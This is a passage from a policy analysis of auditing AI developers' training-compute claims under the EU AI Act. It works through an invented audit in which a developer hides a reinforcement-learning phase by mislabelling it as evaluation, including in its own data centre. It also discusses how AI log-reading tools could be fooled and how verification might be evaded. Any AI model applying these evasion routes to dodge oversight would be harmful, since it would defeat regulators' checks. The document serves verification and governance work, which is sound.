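
Shares are harder to match than salaries, because an engineer who expects her employer's shares to triple may not leave for a good salary elsewhere. Some engineers might still prefer auditing for its public purpose or shorter hours. But if the market had only five specialists and developers hired two of them, it would lose 40% of its capacity. A sensible scheme would train about twice as many specialists as it needs and use them part-time.

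A public inspectorate that pays civil service salaries could borrow specialists for a few weeks at a time if it had permanent staff who knew what to ask them.

### Headcount, expertise or independence?

Auditing firms could spare a few dozen people, so headcount doesn't look like the limit. Expertise is scarcer, but how scarce depends on who is allowed to use it. If a fifth of the auditor-days need a hardware or training expert, the low case requires about five full-time experts and the high case 32.

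The following numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly the pool of potential auditors shrinks. Suppose 2,000 people worldwide can judge whether a large training run's utilisation figure is plausible.

- If 90% work for developers, cloud companies or chip makers, 200 remain.
- If half of those own relevant shares or recently left a developer, 100 remain.
- If one in five of those wants to do audits, 20 remain.

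That would be enough for the low case but not for the high one. Without the first two conditions, 400 people would be available, more than enough for both cases. Independence would therefore be the binding limit on the number of experts, at least with these numbers. Raising pay would help with the last step, but it would not make people eligible if their shares disqualify them.

Independence also depends on the client. An engineer who left one developer and sold her shares may have no financial reason to favour or harm another. But the second developer could still object to showing its training records to someone who might go back to work for a competitor. A confidentiality agreement helps, but she would still remember what she had read.

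### Mixed teams and secondments

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or use subcontractors when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. In a compute audit, an accounting firm could lead and check the invoices while a supercomputing centre examined utilisation. The firm wouldn't depend on one developer because it would have clients in other industries, and the centre would provide staff whom the firm couldn't hire.

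If an accountant confirms the chip-hours and an engineer confirms the utilisation, both might miss that the hours include a phase to which that utilisation doesn't apply. The team leader should therefore recalculate the total from the original records and ask both to explain any difference.

Secondments could provide enough experts for the low case. That case needs five full-time experts, who would work about 720 days a year in total. Twenty-four engineers from supercomputing centres could cover this by giving 30 days each, while keeping their jobs and staying familiar with new hardware. The high case would need 160 such engineers, which seems far too many to borrow.

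Seconding someone from an AI developer is riskier. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A rule that barred people only from developers they had recently worked for or audited would restrict them little. With ten developers of similar size, a former employee of one could still work on about 90% of the audits. Banning auditors from later joining *any* developer would protect independence better, but many good engineers would then refuse to become auditors.

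The engineer's old employer also shouldn't keep paying her during the secondment. Otherwise she would be judging a competitor's claim while her career still depended on a developer.

### AI tools for reading logs

An AI model could match job records with invoices, sort jobs into training and evaluation, and flag missing hours. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for developers to share directly.

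This could save a lot of routine work. If half of a 60-day audit is spent reading records and a tool halves that time, the audit takes 45 days and the low case needs 18 people on audit teams instead of 24. The 12 days of expert work would remain, so the scarcest people would do a larger share of each audit.

The tools also make mistakes, which matter more when the jobs involved used more compute. In the earlier cluster, 50 of 10,000 jobs used 90% of the compute. Staff could check those 50 themselves and use the tool to sort the rest. If it wrongly excluded jobs that used 2% of the remaining compute, the total would be 0.2% too low, well within a 2% materiality level.

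That works only if the tool's mistakes are fairly random. If it relies on job names, a developer could label training jobs as evaluations and split them into many small ones. The tool might then exclude all of them, and its report would still look consistent. So staff should also check a random sample of the excluded jobs against the code each one ran.

Supervisors can test a tool much more thoroughly than they can test a person because they can plant hundreds of errors in invented logs with little effort. If the tool finds all of 20 planted errors, it could still be missing up to 14% of errors of that kind (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it finds all of 300, the figure falls to about 1%. Supervisors would have to repeat the test whenever someone updated the model, and include new kinds of error so that the tool's maker couldn't train it to pass.

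The model's maker may also be one of the companies under audit. Developers would reasonably refuse to have their logs sent to a competitor's model, and an auditor shouldn't rely on a developer's own model to check that developer's claim. The auditor could instead download a model and run it on a secure computer at the developer's site, so the logs would stay there. Such a model might be less capable than the best commercial ones, but it may be good enough to match invoices with job records.

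## One audit of a training run, step by step

Articles 8 to 28 of the EU's verification regulation give qualified staff a procedure for verifying emissions, from the first contact with a client to the signed opinion. The invented case below applies that procedure to a compute claim.

A developer reports that it trained a language model with 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 120 billion parameters × 12 trillion tokens). This is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so the developer believes it has no duty to notify anyone. It rented 8,192 H100s for 60 days from an unaffiliated cloud company and says pre-training took 36 of those days. It wants an auditor to confirm the FLOP figure with reasonable assurance.

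### Accepting the engagement

Before signing a contract, an emissions verifier must evaluate the risks of the job, check that its accreditation covers the work and estimate the hours needed. The European Commission requires the estimate to reflect the complexity of the plant, the materiality level, the quality of the client's controls and the location of the data.

A compute auditor would also check whether the threshold applies to the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an example in which a large model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose. This developer's model writes text and code, so it counts.

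At this stage the auditor has only the developer's description of the run, and the developer could make it sound simpler than it is to get a cheaper quote. The emissions rules offer one cross-check by requiring that a new verifier receive the previous year's verification report if another firm did that work. The auditor should also get the developer's written permission to contact the cloud company directly, and should ask before signing the contract in case the developer refuses.

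An emissions verifier may refuse to approve a report because the authority hasn't approved the monitoring plan. This rule can't be copied unchanged for compute audits, because nobody approves a developer's method in advance and an auditor could therefore refuse every claim. The auditor would instead need a dated description of the method that the developer wrote before the audit.

### Strategic analysis

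The auditor next studies what the developer did and how figures from the cluster end up in the claim. The auditor asks for the model's configuration, a list of training phases, the names of the systems that hold the data, and any correspondence with the AI Office.

The developer's list has one large phase, pre-training, and a note that "light fine-tuning" took less than 1% of the total and isn't included. That figure could be right. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For Tülu 405B, a model of the same size, they estimate that one stage of training on which answers people prefer took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the total. But they also cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training.

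This developer advertises its model as good at mathematical reasoning, so the auditor doubts the 1%. Advertising is weak evidence because it may be exaggerated. A better test is to compare the released model with the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) from pre-training. If the two differ, someone trained the model further, although the comparison doesn't show how much compute that took.

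### Risk analysis

Emissions verifiers compare totals before they test any details. Here the auditor starts with the hardware-based formula:

8,192 chips × 36 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 trillion × 38% = 9.58 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The result is 11% above the claim but still below the threshold. A few more sums show where an error would matter:

- At full speed, the chips could have performed 2.52 × 10²⁵ operations in 36 days, so their number and the dates alone can't confirm the claim.
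- The hardware-based total would reach the threshold at 39.7% utilisation, less than two percentage points above the reported figure.
- The claim is 1.36 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold. At 38% utilisation, that is about 1.0 million chip-hours.
- The developer paid for 11.8 million chip-hours, and the declared run accounts for 7.1 million. The other 4.7 million could contain an omitted phase several times larger than the one needed to cross the threshold.

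The last point is the greatest risk. If the developer's risk assessment omits it, the auditor would have to point that out under the emissions rules.

### The verification plan

The plan has three parts under the European Commission's rules: a programme of work, a plan for testing the client's controls, and a plan for sampling data. For this claim, the core of it might look like this:

| What the auditor tests | Evidence | Who could falsify it | Independent cross-check |
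|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | Configuration file | Engineers, by supplying another model's file | Count the parameters in the released model |
| 12 trillion tokens | Logs of the software that feeds in the data | The training team | Rerun a few steps between checkpoints and count the tokens per step |
| 8,192 chips for 36 days | Scheduler logs | The cluster's administrators | Usage records sent directly by the cloud company |
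| 38% utilisation | Performance counters on the chips | Performance engineers | Measure the operations per token in a short test run |
| No other large phase | The developer's list | Whoever prepared the claim | Invoice, energy data, checkpoints and separate interviews |

The materiality level is 5% of the claim, or 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A stricter test applies to errors that would move the total across the threshold. The auditor must revise the plan if it finds new risks.

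### Explaining the 11% gap

The gap between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the developer didn't derive one from the other. The auditor asks four questions:

1. Did the utilisation figure include operations that needn't count?
2. How long were the training texts, and how much work did attention add?
3. Did the 36 days include evaluations or other jobs?
4. Did the whole run use the 16-bit format that the peak speed assumes?

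The engineers answer that the texts were short, so attention added only about 1%. The 38% came from counters that record every operation, and the training software calculated about 30% of its intermediate results twice to save memory. Computing the model's output takes two of the usual six operations, so repeating 30% of that work adds 10% to the total. The European Commission's guidelines don't require recomputation to be counted.

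This explains nearly all the gap, but so far the auditor has only the developer's word for it. The configuration file should show which results the software recalculated. The auditor can also load a checkpoint onto a few dozen rented chips and run some training steps. This will show how many operations the software performs per token, though it won't reproduce the speed of 8,192 chips.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that training twice with identical code and data can produce different parameters, so the auditor can only look for a close match. A developer could also design code and data specifically to pass a partial rerun, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved problem.

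Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the two estimates, 9.10 × 10²⁴. This is a sensible default for a regulator that can't investigate the gap, but an auditor who knows its cause doesn't need it. Here the mean would also include operations that the guidelines exclude.

So the declared run passes. If the audit had covered only that run, the auditor could now approve the figure.

### The other 4.7 million chip-hours

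The cloud company's invoice gives the total that the developer has to explain. The company could falsify it but has little reason to. The scheduler logs, which the developer controls, divide the chip-hours outside the declared run as follows:

| Label in the logs | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2.12 million |
| Experiments and failed runs | 1.10 million |
| Idle or under repair | 0.85 million |
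| Staff use and product tests | 0.50 million |
| No record | 0.15 million |
| **Total** | **4.72 million** |

The first line is suspicious because it lists evaluating the model as taking 30% as many chip-hours as pre-training it. The auditor inspects a sample of the evaluation jobs and finds one whose code changes the model's parameters, which an evaluation never does.

The auditor therefore asks for the cause and checks every large job with the same label. These jobs form a reinforcement-learning run on 4,096 chips that lasted 17 days and used 1.67 million chip-hours. The engineers say that the project began as an evaluation and nobody changed the label. The developer's figure is wrong whether or not that was an honest mistake.

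Outside records help confirm the finding. Besides bills, cloud companies hold data on traffic between chips and between servers, which Erben and colleagues suggest using to measure a workload's size. Here, the records show heavy traffic among the 4,096 chips for 17 days. Separate evaluation jobs wouldn't normally need to exchange so much data for so long.

Energy data are less useful here. The 4,096 chips would draw about 6 megawatts and use 2.5 gigawatt-hours over 17 days, but they could use a similar amount while evaluating a model. The data are better for checking whether chips labeled "idle" were in fact idle. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but Erben and colleagues note that such data would have to be detailed enough to be useful for verification. A yearly total for the building wouldn't be enough, so the auditor asks the cloud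 company for hourly readings.

The auditor also interviews the pre-training and post-training engineers separately and asks each when the model became good at mathematics. Managers could coach the engineers, but consistent answers to unexpected questions are hard to prepare. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple to introduce, but the value of interviews depends on how well people can lie.

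The auditor also needs to check the experiments, because their 1.10 million chip-hours at 38% utilisation come to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would also be enough to cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues would leave out branches that the developer discarded, but would count the extra compute behind a supposedly discarded model if the developer merged it into the final one. The auditor therefore traces the released model back through its checkpoints and finds no contribution from the experiments.

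### Does the omitted run count?

In the reinforcement-learning run, the model wrote answers totalling 4.75 trillion tokens, and the developer trained it on the best 0.5 trillion. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes six:

(2 × 120 billion × 4.75 trillion) + (6 × 120 billion × 0.5 trillion) = 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The first term is 1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second is 0.36 × 10²⁴, for a sum of 1.50 × 10²⁴. As a cross-check, 4,096 chips running for 17 days at 25% utilisation give 1.49 × 10²⁴. The omitted run brings the model's total to 10.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over the threshold.

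The developer could object that only the second term is training. Its total would then be 9.0 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, so the classification depends on whether writing the answers counts as training.

Erben and colleagues propose that, in doubtful cases, compute should count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. In this run, the model generated answers as it learned, and the developer used them to train that same model, so the compute that produced them counts under the second criterion.

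Their clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of the operations.

The Commission's rule on private synthetic data leads to the same result.

A second, stronger objection is that the omitted run could be exempt from detailed tracking. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks about them, and the omitted run is 14.8% of the corrected total. They chose 20% because it is slightly more than the difference that typically remains between two honest estimates, and because compute thresholds usually differ by a factor of ten.

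That reasoning works for models far from the threshold. For a model close to it, the exemption is large enough to exclude the phase that determines the classification. The exemption is also only a proposal by outside experts, and the auditor has to follow the Commission's guidelines.

### Asking for a correction

The auditor now asks the developer to correct the report. The omission is clearly material, since it is 17% of the reported figure and changes the model's legal classification.

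The auditor then has to check the corrected report as carefully as the first. Under the European Commission's rules, a verifier reviews the operator's reasons for any difference between the final data and earlier versions. Suppose the developer adds the 1.5 × 10²⁴ but also says it recounted its pre-training data and found only 11.8 trillion tokens. This revision of less than 2% would bring the total to 9.996 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. The auditor would compare the new count with the original logs and the checkpoints, which in this case both show 12 trillion.

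### The independent review

The independent reviewer works from the audit file, which the team could have falsified, for example by recording interviews that never took place. The reviewer should therefore read the records that came directly from the cloud company rather than rely on the team's summary of them.

A good reviewer questions the 25% utilisation in the reinforcement-learning phase. At 22%, the hardware-based estimate for that phase falls to 1.31 × 10²⁴, and the model's total to 9.95 × 10²⁴. The token counts support 25%, so the reviewer asks how the team checked them. The team replies that it counted the tokens in a random sample of the saved answers and compared the number of answers with the storage company's records.

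If the developer sends new evidence after the review, the reviewer must also examine any resulting changes. A person authorised by the audit firm then signs the report.

### The opinion

**If the developer corrects the report**, the auditor can give the first of the four opinions, that the report is satisfactory:

> "The reported training compute of 10.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP is free from material misstatement."

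The opinion is positive even though the model is now above the threshold, because the auditor's job is to check the figure. The developer has to notify the Commission and may already be late in doing so. If the reinforcement learning ran at a steady pace, the total crossed the threshold on day 16 of 17, and the developer could have known from its plans before then. The auditor could record the dates and leave the Commission to decide whether the notification was late.

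**If the developer refuses**, the auditor gives the second opinion:

> "The report contains a material misstatement that the developer did not correct. It omits a reinforcement-learning phase of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17% of the reported figure. With this phase, the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP."

The European Commission requires enough detail for the authority to understand the size and nature of the error, where it is in the report and why it is material. The Commission's 30% margin doesn't excuse the omission, because the developer knows about it.

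**If the auditor has too little evidence**, the third opinion applies. Suppose the developer had deleted the answers and the performance counters for the reinforcement-learning run. The auditor would know the chip-hours but might only be able to narrow the utilisation to between 15% and 30%. The model's total could then be anywhere from 9.5 × 10²⁴ to 10.4 × 10²⁴. The original claim would still be materially wrong, but the auditor couldn't confirm a corrected total.

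The fourth opinion applies if departures from the method leave too much unclear, for instance if the developer switched halfway through from counting tokens to estimating them and didn't record when.

Under the emissions rules, the verifier gives its report to the operator, which submits it to the authority. This works because every operator has to submit a report each year, so the authority notices if one is missing. A developer that says it is below the threshold has no such deadline, and could withhold a negative opinion without the AI Office noticing. A compute auditor should therefore send every opinion directly to the AI Office.

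### The same audit in the developer's own data centre

Now suppose the developer owns the chips and the building, and there is no outside record of the cluster. The developer has removed the reinforcement-learning jobs from its logs and marked the chips as idle for those 17 days.

The auditor no longer has a cloud company's invoice or traffic records. The chip maker's invoice confirms how many chips the developer bought, but not what it did with them. The electricity company meters only the whole site, which draws about 100 megawatts for other work. The hidden run's 6 megawatts could easily fall within the ordinary variation in that load.

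The declared run still passes every test. The scheduler logs, the counters and the developer's own energy readings match because the same people could edit all three.

Comparing checkpoints is now the auditor's best chance of finding the omission. The released model differs from the final pre-training checkpoint, so the developer has to show how one became the other. It might present a small fine-tuning run as the only later phase. But the hidden phase must fall between two checkpoints, and the parameters will probably have changed more there than the declared steps can explain. The auditor should compare all the intervals, then rerun some steps in the suspicious ones and at the transitions between phases. A developer could try to invent intermediate checkpoints, and nobody has yet shown that a partial rerun would reliably expose them.

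The developer's staff are the other source it can't fully control. If 30 people worked on the reinforcement learning, all of them would have to keep the secret. Baker and colleagues think the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections, but a private auditor can't promise an American engineer that EU law will protect her. The auditor can at least give every employee a confidential way to contact it without going through a manager.

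If the checkpoints and interviews raise no doubts, the auditor could still confirm the compute used in pre-training, but it shouldn't approve the claim that the model is below the threshold. A hidden phase of 1.36 × 10²⁴ FLOP would make that claim false, and the auditor has no independent evidence ruling one out. It should therefore give the third opinion, insufficient evidence.

This is hard on an honest developer, which would receive the same opinion as a dishonest one. The emissions rules also don't clearly cover this case, because they let a verifier give this opinion when data are missing, while here the records look complete but all come from one company. A compute rule should therefore require at least one record from outside the developer's control for a claim just below the threshold.

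An honest developer could arrange such a record before training begins by having an outside firm install and seal a power meter on the cluster's own supply. Baker and colleagues think such sensors could be added to existing data centres, although methods for interpreting their readings still need work. In this case, a simple reading might be enough to show that 4,096 supposedly idle chips were busy for 17 days.

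Signed training records would go further. Aguirre and Millet describe a prototype, built by the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security, that uses a security chip in the server to link a model's final parameters to the code, data and compute that produced them. If every phase had a signed record like this, the auditor could follow the records from the first checkpoint to the released model, and an omitted phase would leave a gap. In July 2024 the prototype covered only fine-tuning, ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and hadn't had an outside audit. The developer would also have to install the system before the run, because it can't certify training that has already happened.
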